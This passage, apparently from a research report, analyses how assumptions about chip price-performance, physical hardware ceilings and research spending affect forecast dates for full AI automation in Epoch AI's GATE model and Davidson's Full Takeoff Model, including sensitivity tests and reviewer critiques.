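A sudden stop in the next few years would delay automation far more than a low ceiling would. If H grew at 27.5% a year until 2030 and then stopped, it would have gained 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is 0.5 less than GATE's default gives by 2035 and 1.3 less than it gives by 2045. The 2035 shortfall would delay automation by about eleven months, and the 2045 shortfall would delay it by about two and a half years.

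Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* does forecast a stop on roughly this schedule. It attributes nearly all past progress in GPU speed to smaller transistors and more cores. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and concludes that progress will end between roughly 2027 and 2035. But the forecast is for the peak speed of a chip, while H measures speed per dollar. Manufacturers could keep cutting prices after speeds level off, and designers could devote more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses. The forecast is a reason to take an early slowdown seriously, but it doesn't show that H would stop.

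Cost could also limit H. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, compared with a purchase price of $30,000. Energy sets the limit only if the chip's price falls far below the cost of powering it. If factories and packaging stay expensive, H will level off below the ceiling even if engineers reach the energy limit.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, may also be a limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that computing speed doubles every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth doubles only every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed would rise about twentyfold over ten years and bandwidth about fivefold, leaving each operation with about a quarter of today's bandwidth. H measures peak speed, so the model would include the full gain in speed even if chips spent more of their time waiting for data.

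Researchers also disagree about how close CMOS is to its energy limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit at about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules), only seven times better than an H100. In GATE's formula, that would leave 2.6 orders of magnitude of headroom, just below the bottom of the model's range. The article cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their limit is about 3.4 femtojoules for 16-bit arithmetic. They list roughly 150 femtojoules as the energy a 16-bit operation uses on existing chips, excluding the energy used to move data, so 100 femtojoules looks closer to what current arithmetic uses than to a limit.

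*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about whether conventional engineering can reach the theoretical limit that Ho and colleagues set for ordinary chips. That limit falls between 1 and 100 femtojoules, a range the paper treats as a target for devices beyond digital CMOS.

### Beyond today's chips

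Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies that could raise the ceiling: analog and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy they use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much these might add. It uses a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency for the current technology, then calculates the limit for any chip that erases information as it computes.

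By Landauer's principle, one joule can erase at most 3e20 bits. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation takes about ten erasures, so the limit is 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above its figure of 1e13 for today's chips. This gap covers only energy efficiency, whereas GATE's five orders of magnitude also include cheaper chips and electricity.

Reversible computing could in principle go past even Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information. Its circuits switch slowly and recover most of the energy they would otherwise lose as heat, a method called adiabatic switching. *Design Automation for Adiabatic Circuits* (2018) reports no known fundamental limit on the efficiency of this energy recovery. *Back to the Future* (2018) argues that reversible computing is the only physically possible way to keep improving the efficiency of general computing indefinitely.

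*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing such circuits, describes two practical difficulties. Adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one to one. When one erases information, it loses as much energy as an ordinary switch, which is far more than Landauer's minimum.

This trade would make AI computing more expensive at today's prices. The H100 costs $30,000 and uses $3,000 of electricity. If a reversible version cost the same to make but ran at half the speed, the same work would need two chips, which would raise the hardware bill to $60,000 and cut the electricity bill to $1,500. Reversible computing lowers the total cost only when electricity costs more than the chip. GATE assumes this is true at its ceiling, but today electricity costs far less than the chip. Reversible computing could therefore raise the ceiling a long way without making AI computing cheaper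 over the next decade.

### When hardware research accelerates

All of this assumes that research keeps raising H at roughly its current pace. If H rises faster, it reaches its ceiling sooner, and the ceiling's level starts to matter.

With GATE's defaults, including the credit for running AI longer on each task, the largest training run has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude from early 2025 before AI can do every task. The table gives the years until the run is large enough, again calculated by hand with φ = 0. It assumes that better algorithms and higher spending together supply 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and that better chips supply the rest. It also treats every chip as new, so it slightly overstates how quickly better hardware helps.

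| Growth of H from research alone, per year | Headroom 3 | Headroom 5 | Headroom 7 | Gap between 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 17.1 years | 16.6 years | 16.5 years | 7 months |
| 82.5% (three times faster) | 14.6 years | 13.1 years | 12.5 years | 2 years |
| 275% (ten times faster) | 13.3 years | 9.5 years | 7.8 years | 5.5 years |

Research that is ten times as productive brings automation forward by almost nine years if there are seven orders of magnitude of headroom, but by less than four years if there are three. A low ceiling therefore matters mainly because it limits how much a surge in research can speed up automation.

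Whether such a surge can happen depends on the spending exponent λ. At GATE's default of 0.14, tripling the growth rate of H would take about 2,500 times as much research spending, or roughly $250 trillion a year, which is more than twice current world output. At λ = 1, it would take only $300 billion a year. A user who keeps the default λ can therefore largely ignore the ceiling when estimating an early date, but one who raises λ needs to consider the ceiling and λ together.

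AI could also speed up hardware research by doing part of it, as in Davidson's model, but it would probably speed up work on algorithms too. If chips, algorithms and spending all improved ten times faster, all the times in the table's top row would shrink tenfold, and the seven-month gap would shrink to about three weeks. The ceiling moves the date by years only when hardware research accelerates more than the other sources of effective compute.

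### The ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model has a hardware ceiling too, but applies it to the returns to hardware research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the model lowers those returns from today's 5.2 towards zero as chips approach their physical limits. If returns fell to 2.6, each doubling of FLOP per dollar would take 31% more research than the last, compared with 14% more at today's returns. If they fell to 1, each doubling would take twice as much research as the last.

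Halving the returns to hardware research halves the pace of hardware progress for a given growth in cumulative research, much as a damping factor of one half does in GATE.

Epoch AI sets GATE's ceiling using a method it credits to Davidson, which multiplies the maximum possible FLOP per joule by the maximum possible joules per dollar, then spreads the result over the hardware's life. Davidson mainly extrapolated from the historical record, because a detailed study of how long current chip technology can keep improving was beyond the project's scope. Davidson accepts that a closer look might show this to be too optimistic, but doesn't think this is obvious. The model already makes each improvement harder to find than the last, and the falling returns make it harder still. A new kind of hardware might also improve faster than the current kind.

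How quickly returns fall on the way to a ceiling matters, as well as where the ceiling is. In a footnote about software, Davidson asks whether returns fall with the linear or the logarithmic distance to the limit. If they fall with linear distance, they hardly change until the last order of magnitude, whereas with logarithmic distance they decline with every doubling.

The same choice arises for hardware, and GATE uses the logarithmic version. A linear version would multiply growth by 1 − H / Hmax, which is still 0.9 when H is a tenth of the ceiling. In the simple case with 27.5% growth and the default ceiling, H would gain 2.39 orders of magnitude in twenty years instead of 1.90. The difference is worth about a year. Over twenty years, the choice of formula therefore matters more than whether the ceiling is 1e21 or 1e25.

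### A limit on the world's total computing

GATE also limits how much computing the whole world can do in a year, no matter how many chips people buy. The limit exists because computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can radiate only so much heat without warming up.

By default, the limit is 2e38 FLOP per year. Epoch AI estimated that the Earth radiates about 5e24 joules a year, allowed computing to use 1% of that amount, and multiplied by the CMOS energy limit:

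5e22 joules per year × 5e15 FLOP per joule ≈ 2e38 FLOP per year

One percent is about 100 times all the energy people use today. If this energy came from a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear power, it would warm the Earth by about 0.75 °C, according to the simple radiation formula that Epoch AI uses. Solar panels would add less heat, because much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the Earth anyway.

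Estimates of the limit range from 8.6e34 to 5e41. The low end combines today's energy use with chips two standard deviations less efficient than the central estimate. The high end combines chips two standard deviations more efficient with all the energy the Earth radiates. By the same formula, adding that much heat to sunlight would warm the planet by almost 60 °C, so the high end is implausible for computing on Earth.

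Forethought also puts the energy ceiling far above current levels. It estimates that Earth-based solar power could capture about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now, and that AI's share of electricity could rise from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. Together, these increases would raise the energy available to AI chips by about five orders of magnitude.

GATE applies the limit with a formula that bends smoothly:

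usable computing = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

Q is the computing that the world's chips could do in a year, and C_L is the limit on usable computing. When Q is 1% of C_L, the formula reduces usable computing by about 1%. When Q is 10% of C_L, the reduction is 9%, a delay of about a month. When Q equals C_L, half of Q is unusable, a delay of about seven months. Even when Q is ten times C_L, usable computing is only 91% of C_L.

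Computing today is far below these levels. *GATE* starts with 1e28 FLOP per year for running AI systems, ten orders of magnitude below the default limit. Cost would limit computing long before heat did. Even at the maximum hardware efficiency of 1e23, buying enough chips to reach the limit would cost $2 quadrillion, about twenty years of current world output.

Both ceilings depend on the same CMOS estimate, so changing it should change both. For instance, using the 16-bit figure lowers the total-computing limit to about 1.5e37. In GATE, the two ceilings are separate settings, so a user who corrects one has to correct the other by hand.

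The limit on total computing affects the automation date only in extreme cases. Even if algorithms never improved, the 1e34 FLOP training run that is enough under GATE's default settings would take about 12% of the world's computing for a year at the lowest limit in GATE's range. With the highest training requirement, 1e41 FLOP, the equivalent run would need about 3e38 FLOP, which is more than a year of the world's computing at the default limit. But the limit applies to physical operations, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms would cut the time to about two months.

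## Starting research spending and its room to grow

How much hardware research can speed up depends partly on how far its budget can rise from today's level. GATE starts from $100 billion a year and lets users enter anything from $10 billion to $1 trillion, though most of that range is implausible. If automation is ten years away, varying the starting budget across the full range moves the date by less than two years at the default spending exponent (λ = 0.14).

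### One company's budget, scaled up

The $100 billion comes from five companies' research budgets for 2022, which *GATE* lists as $17.5 billion for Intel, $5.47 billion for TSMC, $5.3 billion for Nvidia, $5 billion for AMD and $3.4 billion for ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Epoch AI assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow a Zipf distribution. In such a distribution the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on:

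$17.5 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ $90 billion

Epoch AI rounded this up to $100 billion.

The number of firms has little effect on the total, which is $79 billion with 50 firms and $103 billion with 200. Intel's budget matters much more, because the total is 5.2 times that figure. Fitting the same curve to TSMC, second on the list, gives a world total of only $57 billion. Fitting it to Nvidia, AMD or ASML gives $83 billion, $104 billion or $88 billion respectively. The *Takeoff speeds report* has a separate figure of about $70 billion for research across the semiconductor industry, so $100 billion is about right for the early 2020s and perhaps a little high.

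The ends of GATE's range are much harder to defend. Intel alone spent more than $10 billion, and the top of the range, $1 trillion, is nearly twice the industry's revenue of $550 billion in Davidson's figures.

The budgets date from before most of the boom in AI chips, so the total for 2025, when the simulation starts, was probably higher. Intel's spending is a poor basis for updating that total, though. If Intel cut its research spending by $1 billion while Nvidia added $5 billion, Epoch AI's method would lower the world total by $5 billion, as long as Intel was still the largest spender.

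### Why a lower starting figure brings automation forward

The starting figure affects GATE through the scaling constant θ, which keeps initial growth in H at 27.5% a year whatever the starting budget. Dividing the growth equation by its starting value makes θ disappear:

growth rate of H = 27.5% × (H / H₀)^(−φ) × (I / I₀)^λ

H₀ and I₀ are the starting values, and the equation omits the ceiling. The result depends on how many times larger spending becomes, so if spending never changes, the starting figure has no effect.

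Suppose research spending rises to 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion. If it starts at $100 billion, this is an 11-fold increase, which multiplies the growth rate by 11^0.14, or 1.4. If it starts at $10 billion, the increase is 110-fold and the growth rate is multiplied by 1.9. The table also shows results for λ = 0.4, Epoch AI's estimate before it converted labour into money. The last column assumes that spending jumps to $1.1 trillion at once and stays there. All calculations in this section were done by hand, not by running GATE.

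| Starting research spending | Increase to $1.1 trillion | Growth factor at λ = 0.14 | Growth factor at λ = 0.4 | Ten-year gain in H at λ = 0.14 (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 110-fold | 1.9 | 6.6 | 1.93 |
| $100 billion | 11-fold | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.46 |
| $1 trillion | 1.1-fold | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

A lower starting figure brings automation forward, because getting 27.5% growth from only $10 billion means that research is very productive and has a lot of room to expand. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the top and bottom rows differ by 20 months. Between $70 billion and $200 billion, a more believable range, the difference is less than five months.

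The one good argument for a figure as low as $10 billion is that most semiconductor research has little to do with AI. Davidson's guess for AI chips alone was a few billion dollars a year. But a forecaster who counts only AI chip research also has to measure returns against that research, and returns measured against Nvidia's budget are about 2 instead of 5.2. By Epoch AI's method, the lower returns raise the difficulty exponent φ from 0.0769 to 0.2, which reduces the ten-year gain in the top row from 1.93 to 1.57 orders of magnitude. The extra room to grow moves the modelled automation date 11 months earlier, and the lower returns move it back about nine months.

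### If the model does not recalibrate

All of this assumes that θ changes when a user changes the starting budget. The GATE paper lists θ as a parameter with its own range, which suggests that a user could change either one alone. The online version, however, appears to recalculate θ automatically when a user changes only the spending. In its documentation, Epoch AI lists initial spending and initial growth as settings but not θ, which it describes as a parameter that fits predicted growth to observed growth.

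The online model's documentation sets the research return ratio at 5.2 and λ at 0.14, which together imply a φ of 0.027, not the paper's 0.0769. With that φ, the paper's θ of 0.192 would make H grow at 218% a year from the start, so the online model would need a θ of about 0.024 to start at 27.5%. If the model follows its documentation, it also avoids the paper's mismatch between ratios of 5.2 and 1.8.

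If θ stayed at 0.192, with the paper's φ, a starting budget of $10 billion would imply initial growth of 20% a year, and $1 trillion would imply 38%. In a model that sets spending growth in advance, an error in the starting budget would persist, and a lower figure would delay automation instead of hastening it. In GATE, the error would disappear as soon as the planner chose a different budget, because with θ fixed, growth depends only on the dollars actually spent.

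The $100 billion is a reference point for fitting the equation. The planner's first research budget can be many times larger, because GATE makes rapid purchases of chips and other capital more expensive but has no such penalty for research.

### Gradual growth in the Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's model, growth in hardware research spending rises to 17% a year after the wake-up, with no sudden jump in spending. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its evidence for this rate "weakly relevant". American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on civilian research by 17% a year from 1950 to 1966. Spending on space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base. Among chip companies with strong demand, ASML raised its research spending by 17% a year between 2016 and 2021, and Nvidia by 19%.

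Some evidence points to faster change. The number of papers related to COVID-19 grew almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. Davidson doubts that the newcomers added nearly as much as existing experts, but takes this as a sign that scientists can move to a new field quickly.

At 17% a year, a budget takes 14 years to grow 11-fold. A cap on hardware research at 1% of world output would therefore have little effect on a takeoff of about five years, the length in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

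The lag in cumulative spending matters much more. If spending has long grown at 5% a year, the accumulated total is 20 times the current year's budget, so a larger budget changes the total slowly. The table shows what happens when budget growth rises to 17%, with returns of 5.2 and without research by AI or the parallelisation penalty.

| Years after the switch | Yearly budget (start = 1) | Cumulative spending (in starting budgets) | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of H |
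|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 24 | 7.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 28 | 8.4% | 44% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 37 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 90 | 14.3% | 74% |

About seven or eight years after the switch, cumulative spending is growing at 10% a year and the yearly budget has more than tripled. Over the first five years, H grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.57 if spending growth had stayed at 5%. The extra research spending therefore brings automation forward by less than five months over that period.

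Davidson considers a one-time jump in budgets plausible, so the gradual forecast may be too slow. If budgets doubled overnight and then grew at 17%, cumulative spending would start growing at 10% immediately. H would gain 1.31 orders of magnitude in five years, worth another 13 months. Raising the growth rate from 17% to 30%, the top of the range Davidson drew from American government research, would be worth only about seven months, so for a short takeoff an early jump matters more than the growth rate that follows.

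The dollar value of the starting budget has no effect on these results. If the industry had always spent half as much as Davidson thought, the yearly budget and the accumulated total would both be half as large, and the growth rates would be the same. The dollar value would matter only if spending reached a cap.

### How GATE's planner moves money

GATE's planner divides spending so that the last dollar in each use brings the same benefit. When hardware research becomes less productive, the planner can move money to software research or chips, but with the default settings neither option does much to reduce the resulting delay in automation.

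Take a planner with $1 trillion to divide between hardware and software research. Software research starts at $5 billion a year in GATE, with software efficiency growing at 70% a year and the same λ of 0.14. If a percentage gain in either kind of efficiency is equally valuable, the best split is about $830 billion for software and $170 billion for hardware. (This ignores ceilings and the growing difficulty of research.)

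If hardware research becomes half as productive, the planner's best response is to move about $87 billion from hardware to software, which raises the software budget by 10%. But at λ = 0.14, that increase speeds up software progress by only 1.4%, which makes up for about 4% of the lost growth. A low λ therefore makes it hard to compensate for lower research returns in one field by spending more in another.

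Buying more chips is expensive for a different reason. The cost of adding chips in *GATE* is

total cost = (Q / 8H) × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]

Q is the computing the world's chips can do in a year, and x is the new capacity added that year as a share of Q. When x is small, the total cost is close to the list price. When x is 1, the year's purchases equal the existing stock, the total cost is ten times the list price, and the last chip costs 27 times its list price. A planner already expanding this fast can't cheaply make up for missing hardware progress by buying more chips.

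The formula also delays the benefit of better chips, because its penalty depends on how much computing capacity the planner adds, not on the number of chips. If x is 1 and H doubles, the same spending adds 28% more capacity that year, rather than 100% more. The rest of the gain follows in later years, as the stock grows and the penalty shrinks. With the stock expanding at this pace, half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) takes about two years to arrive, compared with about eight months if chips always sold at list price. Hardware gains just before full automation therefore affect GATE's date less than the rule of thumb suggests.

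The planner may also cut total AI spending, so it is unclear whether its choices make the model less sensitive to hardware assumptions overall. Moving money within research, at least, saves very little.

### The research wedge

The planner counts everyone's gains from research, including those that go to a company's competitors. Real companies can't collect all of these gains, so they have less reason to invest. GATE has an optional setting for this, the research wedge ξ (xi). The model divides research investment by ξ when the planner works out how much progress the money will buy. The same wedge applies to hardware and software research.

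A wedge of 10 sounds drastic, but dividing the investment by 10 lowers expected growth by a factor of only 10^0.14, or 1.38. Research looks 28% less productive to the planner, not 90%. If the value of progress stays the same, the planner cuts research spending by about 31%. (The formula that Epoch AI prints for the wedge leaves out a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look more attractive as the wedge grew.)

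The effect on progress depends on which returns to research the simulation uses once the planner has chosen a budget. According to the GATE paper, it uses the true returns, so the 31% cut in spending slows the growth of H by only 5%. In the documentation, however, Epoch AI says that the wedge also lowers the real returns to society, and calls it "quite conservative". In that case, growth in H falls by 31%. Over ten years, starting from 27.5% growth, slower hardware progress delays automation by about a month in the first version and nearly eight months in the second. The effect on software research would add to both delays.

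Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely changes the planner's initial investment in AI, which fits this weak response. Adding uncertainty had a larger effect. With a wedge of 10 and a planner who saw a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. These figures include spending on chips, so they don't show how much of the fall was in research.

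In the review of GATE, Golub argues that wedges can have large effects on timelines because investment builds up over time. The low λ makes this unlikely for a wedge on research alone, but Golub is considering a broader set of taxes and subsidies. Golub also questions whether companies do too little AI research. They don't bear the full cost of the risks they create, and some may overinvest in the hope of winning a monopoly. If those incentives are strong enough, the appropriate wedge is below 1, and companies would spend more on research than GATE's planner.

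## What the published sensitivity tests found

The estimates so far come from single equations worked out by hand, while a full simulation also shows how hardware progress combines with automation, investment and further research. Davidson ran sensitivity tests on one such simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and neither the returns to hardware research nor the hardware ceiling was among the seven parameters that mattered most. Epoch AI reports in the *GATE* launch announcement that modest research returns still allow most tasks to be automated within two decades in its model, but it gives no results for hardware settings alone.

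### The seven parameters that most affect takeoff length

Davidson gave each parameter a best guess, a conservative value that slows takeoff and an aggressive value that speeds it up. The test moved one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others fixed. The table lists in order the seven parameters with the largest effect on takeoff length.

| Rank | Parameter | Acts directly on hardware research? |
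|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | No |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | No |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | Yes, along with software research |
| 4 | Returns to software research | No |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy | Yes, along with software research |
| 6 | How much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research | Yes, along with software research |
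| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | No |

Davidson's summary gives this order but not by how many years each assumption changes the result. The detailed sensitivity analysis is in section 7 of the full report, in *Part 2*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduced the model's website, calls the one-at-a-time test "superficial" and gives more weight to the 10,000 random runs.

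The training requirement comes first partly because developers can expand the largest training run by giving it a larger share of the world's AI chips. In 2023, Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would be left by 2030. If the requirement is low, takeoff starts while the share can still grow a lot, and developers can cross much of the gap just by using more of the existing chips. Human investment alone would be enough to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years.

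Three of the seven parameters affect hardware research, so the ranking doesn't show that chip progress is unimportant. The fifth sets how early AI begins to help with hardware research. For example, when AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do 40% of those in chip and software research. The sixth sets how much that help speeds up research. If AI automates half of all research tasks, Davidson's best guess is that research speeds up by a factor of two to eight, depending on how many copies of the AI work on them.

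A rough calculation suggests why hardware returns are not on the list. Davidson's historical estimates range from 4.3 to 7.1 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending. In the first five years after the wake-up, cumulative spending grows about 1.4-fold, which raises H by 0.6 orders of magnitude at the low estimate and 1.0 at the high one. The best-guess takeoff covers four orders of magnitude in five years, so the difference of 0.4 amounts to about six months. AI's own contribution to chip research would make it somewhat larger. By comparison, Davidson's plausible range for the effective FLOP gap spans seven orders of magnitude.

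### A faster takeoff can come later

The ranking is for takeoff length, and a ranking for the automation date could look quite different. With the training requirement fixed, a narrow effective FLOP gap shortens takeoff but delays the automation date, because AI starts to help with research later.

Suppose the largest training run is 1e26 FLOP and full automation takes 1e36 FLOP. Suppose also that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast after that. Automation speeds up takeoff by about the same factor in Davidson's simulations. The hand calculation below leaves out the rest of the model.

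| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Takeoff length (years) | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

Widening the gap from two to six orders of magnitude triples the length of takeoff but brings full automation forward by almost five years. Davidson labels a value "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster, so an "aggressive" value can produce a later date for full automation. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review of Davidson's work, David Schneider-Joseph recommends a warning wherever this might confuse readers, including in the sensitivity analysis.

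Better hardware returns shorten both the wait and the takeoff, so they don't create this conflict. But they have more time to affect the date, which depends on both periods. In the middle row of the table, suppose H improves half as fast as in GATE's default, so that effective compute grows by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.50, and automation still multiplies that growth by 2.5. Takeoff then lasts about five months longer, but full automation comes two years later. The fifth and sixth parameters in Davidson's list have much less effect before takeoff, because AI isn't yet doing much research. Hardware returns would therefore probably rank higher in a test based on dates.

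The two rankings can differ widely. The seventh parameter, the limit on replacing training with longer thinking, comes last in the list for takeoff length, but Davidson found that allowing this substitution brings the best-guess automation date forward by about five years.

### The 10,000 random runs

The best-guess takeoff lasts about five years, but the median in Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis is about three. The analysis randomly varies all the parameters together, so it includes combinations that a one-at-a-time test misses.

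For most parameters, Davidson drew half the values from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best guess was therefore the median before any later filtering.

Davidson based the training requirement on the distribution in biological anchors. He made the requirement ten times higher, because AI that can do every cognitive task is a harder target than "transformative AI". He also lowered the probability that training would take more computing than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

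The draws were correlated. In runs where investment in software research grew quickly, investment in hardware research and training usually did too. High training requirements tended to come with wide FLOP gaps and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects that the correlations were too strong, which would make extreme results too common, though the fixed limits on each parameter have the opposite effect.

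Davidson then filtered out draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, keeping the training requirement from each and redrawing the other parameters. This mostly ruled out wide gaps in runs with low requirements and reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The filter reflects what AI could do in 2023, so anyone repeating the test now would need to update it.

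The smaller gaps cut the median takeoff from about five years to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work cut it to about three. Changing one parameter at a time from the best guess would not show the first effect, because it comes from changing the requirement and the gap together.

The next table gives the spread of results for the main runs and for a second set, in which Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 1e36 to about 1e31 FLOP.

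| Percentile | Automation date, main runs | Takeoff length, main runs (years) | Automation date, lower requirement | Takeoff length, lower requirement (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |

(Takeoff lengths cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Each column is sorted separately, so a row doesn't describe a single run.)

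Lowering the training requirement moves the 80th percentile of dates 26 years earlier. The median moves far less, so the spread narrows. The middle 60% of dates covers about 38 years in the main runs and less than 16 in the runs with the lower requirement.

The published percentiles don't show how much of the spread comes from hardware. One could sort the runs by hardware returns and compare the dates, but doing the same with hardware research spending would be misleading. Spending on hardware and software tends to grow quickly in the same runs, so the comparison would attribute some of the effect of faster software progress to hardware.

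Davidson's own uncertainty about takeoff is even wider than this spread, because the model leaves out sudden leaps in AI ability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in using new systems, which would lengthen it. Adjusting for such limitations, Davidson widened the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years, while the median stayed at about three years.

### How the choice of test affects the ranking

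The effect of one parameter can depend heavily on the values of the others. For example, a harsher parallelisation penalty delays full automation more than twice as much with Davidson's best-guess values as with the aggressive ones. A test that holds the other parameters at their best-guess values would show only the longer delay.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph asked Davidson to average each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and to do the same for pairs of parameters. For hardware, the most useful pair to test would be the spending exponent and the hardware ceiling. The ceiling matters much more when a high exponent lets research accelerate, so varying either alone can hide most of their joint effect.

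A parameter's rank in a sensitivity test also depends on how wide a range the modeller gives each parameter. After a tenfold jump in research spending, varying the spending exponent across GATE's full range changes the ten-year gain in H by 5.2 orders of magnitude. Varying it only from 0.14 to 0.4 changes the gain by one order of magnitude. Narrowing the range could therefore move the exponent well down a ranking, even with the model unchanged.

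The hardware ceiling's low ranking is more secure. Varying the ceiling across its full range in GATE changes the twenty-year gain in H by 0.37 orders of magnitude, while the training requirement's range spans eight orders of magnitude. The requirement's range would have to shrink to less than half an order of magnitude for the two to have similar effects.

Schneider-Joseph also disputes the evidence for the second-ranked parameter, the FLOP gap. The gap should measure the distance between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks for AI, but some of Davidson's evidence concerns progress within a single field, such as the board game Go. Other evidence gives only a minimum, and Schneider-Joseph argues that Davidson should not average minimums as if they were best estimates. A wider gap would mean a slower takeoff and, for the same training requirement, an earlier date.

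### Errors in the equations themselves

Changing a model's parameters can't show that one of its equations has the wrong form. Davidson's model multiplies hardware and software efficiency, so in the model, a new algorithm that saves 90% of the computing saves the same share in training runs of every size. Schneider-Joseph argues that better algorithms often help more in larger runs.

The main evidence in the review is a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To match a transformer given 10 times more computing, an LSTM would need about 15 times more (1.18 orders of magnitude). The transformer's advantage would therefore grow about 150-fold between a run of 1e24 FLOP and one of 1e36. Three such advances would increase the error to several million-fold.

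This would make hardware more important than the model assumes. A tenfold shortfall in H, measured against the older design, would be a loss of 1.18 orders of magnitude instead of one, or about 1.6 after three such advances. Growth in chips and spending would also have a larger effect, so the delay in years would rise by less than those figures suggest.

The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a chess comparison with mixed results. At a small scale, a 2021 program could match a 1998 program using about 100 times less computing. When the 1998 program had 100 times more computing, the 2021 program could match it using about 500 times less. This supports Schneider-Joseph. But when both programs had the same computing, the newer one's lead was slightly smaller at the larger scale, at about 800 rating points instead of 1,000.

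The parallelisation penalty, third in the ranking, raises a similar problem. With the penalty set at 0.7, a thousandfold increase in research effort raises the adjusted input about 126-fold, whether the starting point is a hundred researchers or a billion. In an essay on limits to parallel research, Epoch AI criticises standard growth models for assuming that such gains can continue without limit. Two copies of the same chip design are no more useful than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks. If those tasks ran out, a huge AI workforce would speed up chip research less than any fixed exponent implies.

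Davidson's model also limits how much AI can speed up research, because some tasks require physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. This limit depends on the supply of equipment, not on how well researchers can divide their work.

Comparing the model with real events would help find errors of this kind. Schneider-Joseph suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, while acknowledging that the modellers had partly fitted the parameters to those years. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists validation among its open questions and refers readers to Schneider-Joseph's suggestions. The outside re-run with newer data has already shown that effective compute was growing much faster than the model assumed.

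Reviewers disagree about whether the model's remaining errors make its automation date too early or too late. Kannegieter, who published a review with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later median dates. Schneider-Joseph sees a good chance that new algorithmic tricks will bring automation much sooner than the model predicts, but thinks takeoff could be slower than predicted if no such tricks appear.

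### What Epoch AI has reported for GATE

Epoch AI's two-decade result is weak evidence about the effect of hardware assumptions. The *GATE* announcement describes "modest returns" to hardware and software research together and doesn't give the values used in the runs. Runs that reach automation in four years and in nineteen also both count as successes, so a hardware assumption could delay automation by a decade without changing the result.

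The target is also fairly easy to reach with GATE's default settings. By hand calculation, automating half of all tasks takes a training run about five orders of magnitude larger than the largest at the start of 2025, including the credit for longer thinking. Getting there in twenty years requires growth of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and software efficiency alone initially grows by 0.30 a year. The model could therefore reach the target even if chips stopped improving, as long as software progress kept up most of its initial pace.

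Higher spending makes the target even easier to reach. Epoch AI reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when GATE was released. If the training budget rose in proportion, it would supply up to 1.7 of the five orders of magnitude, though GATE's penalty for rapid expansion would reduce the gain. Software could then reach the target at little more than half its initial rate of progress.

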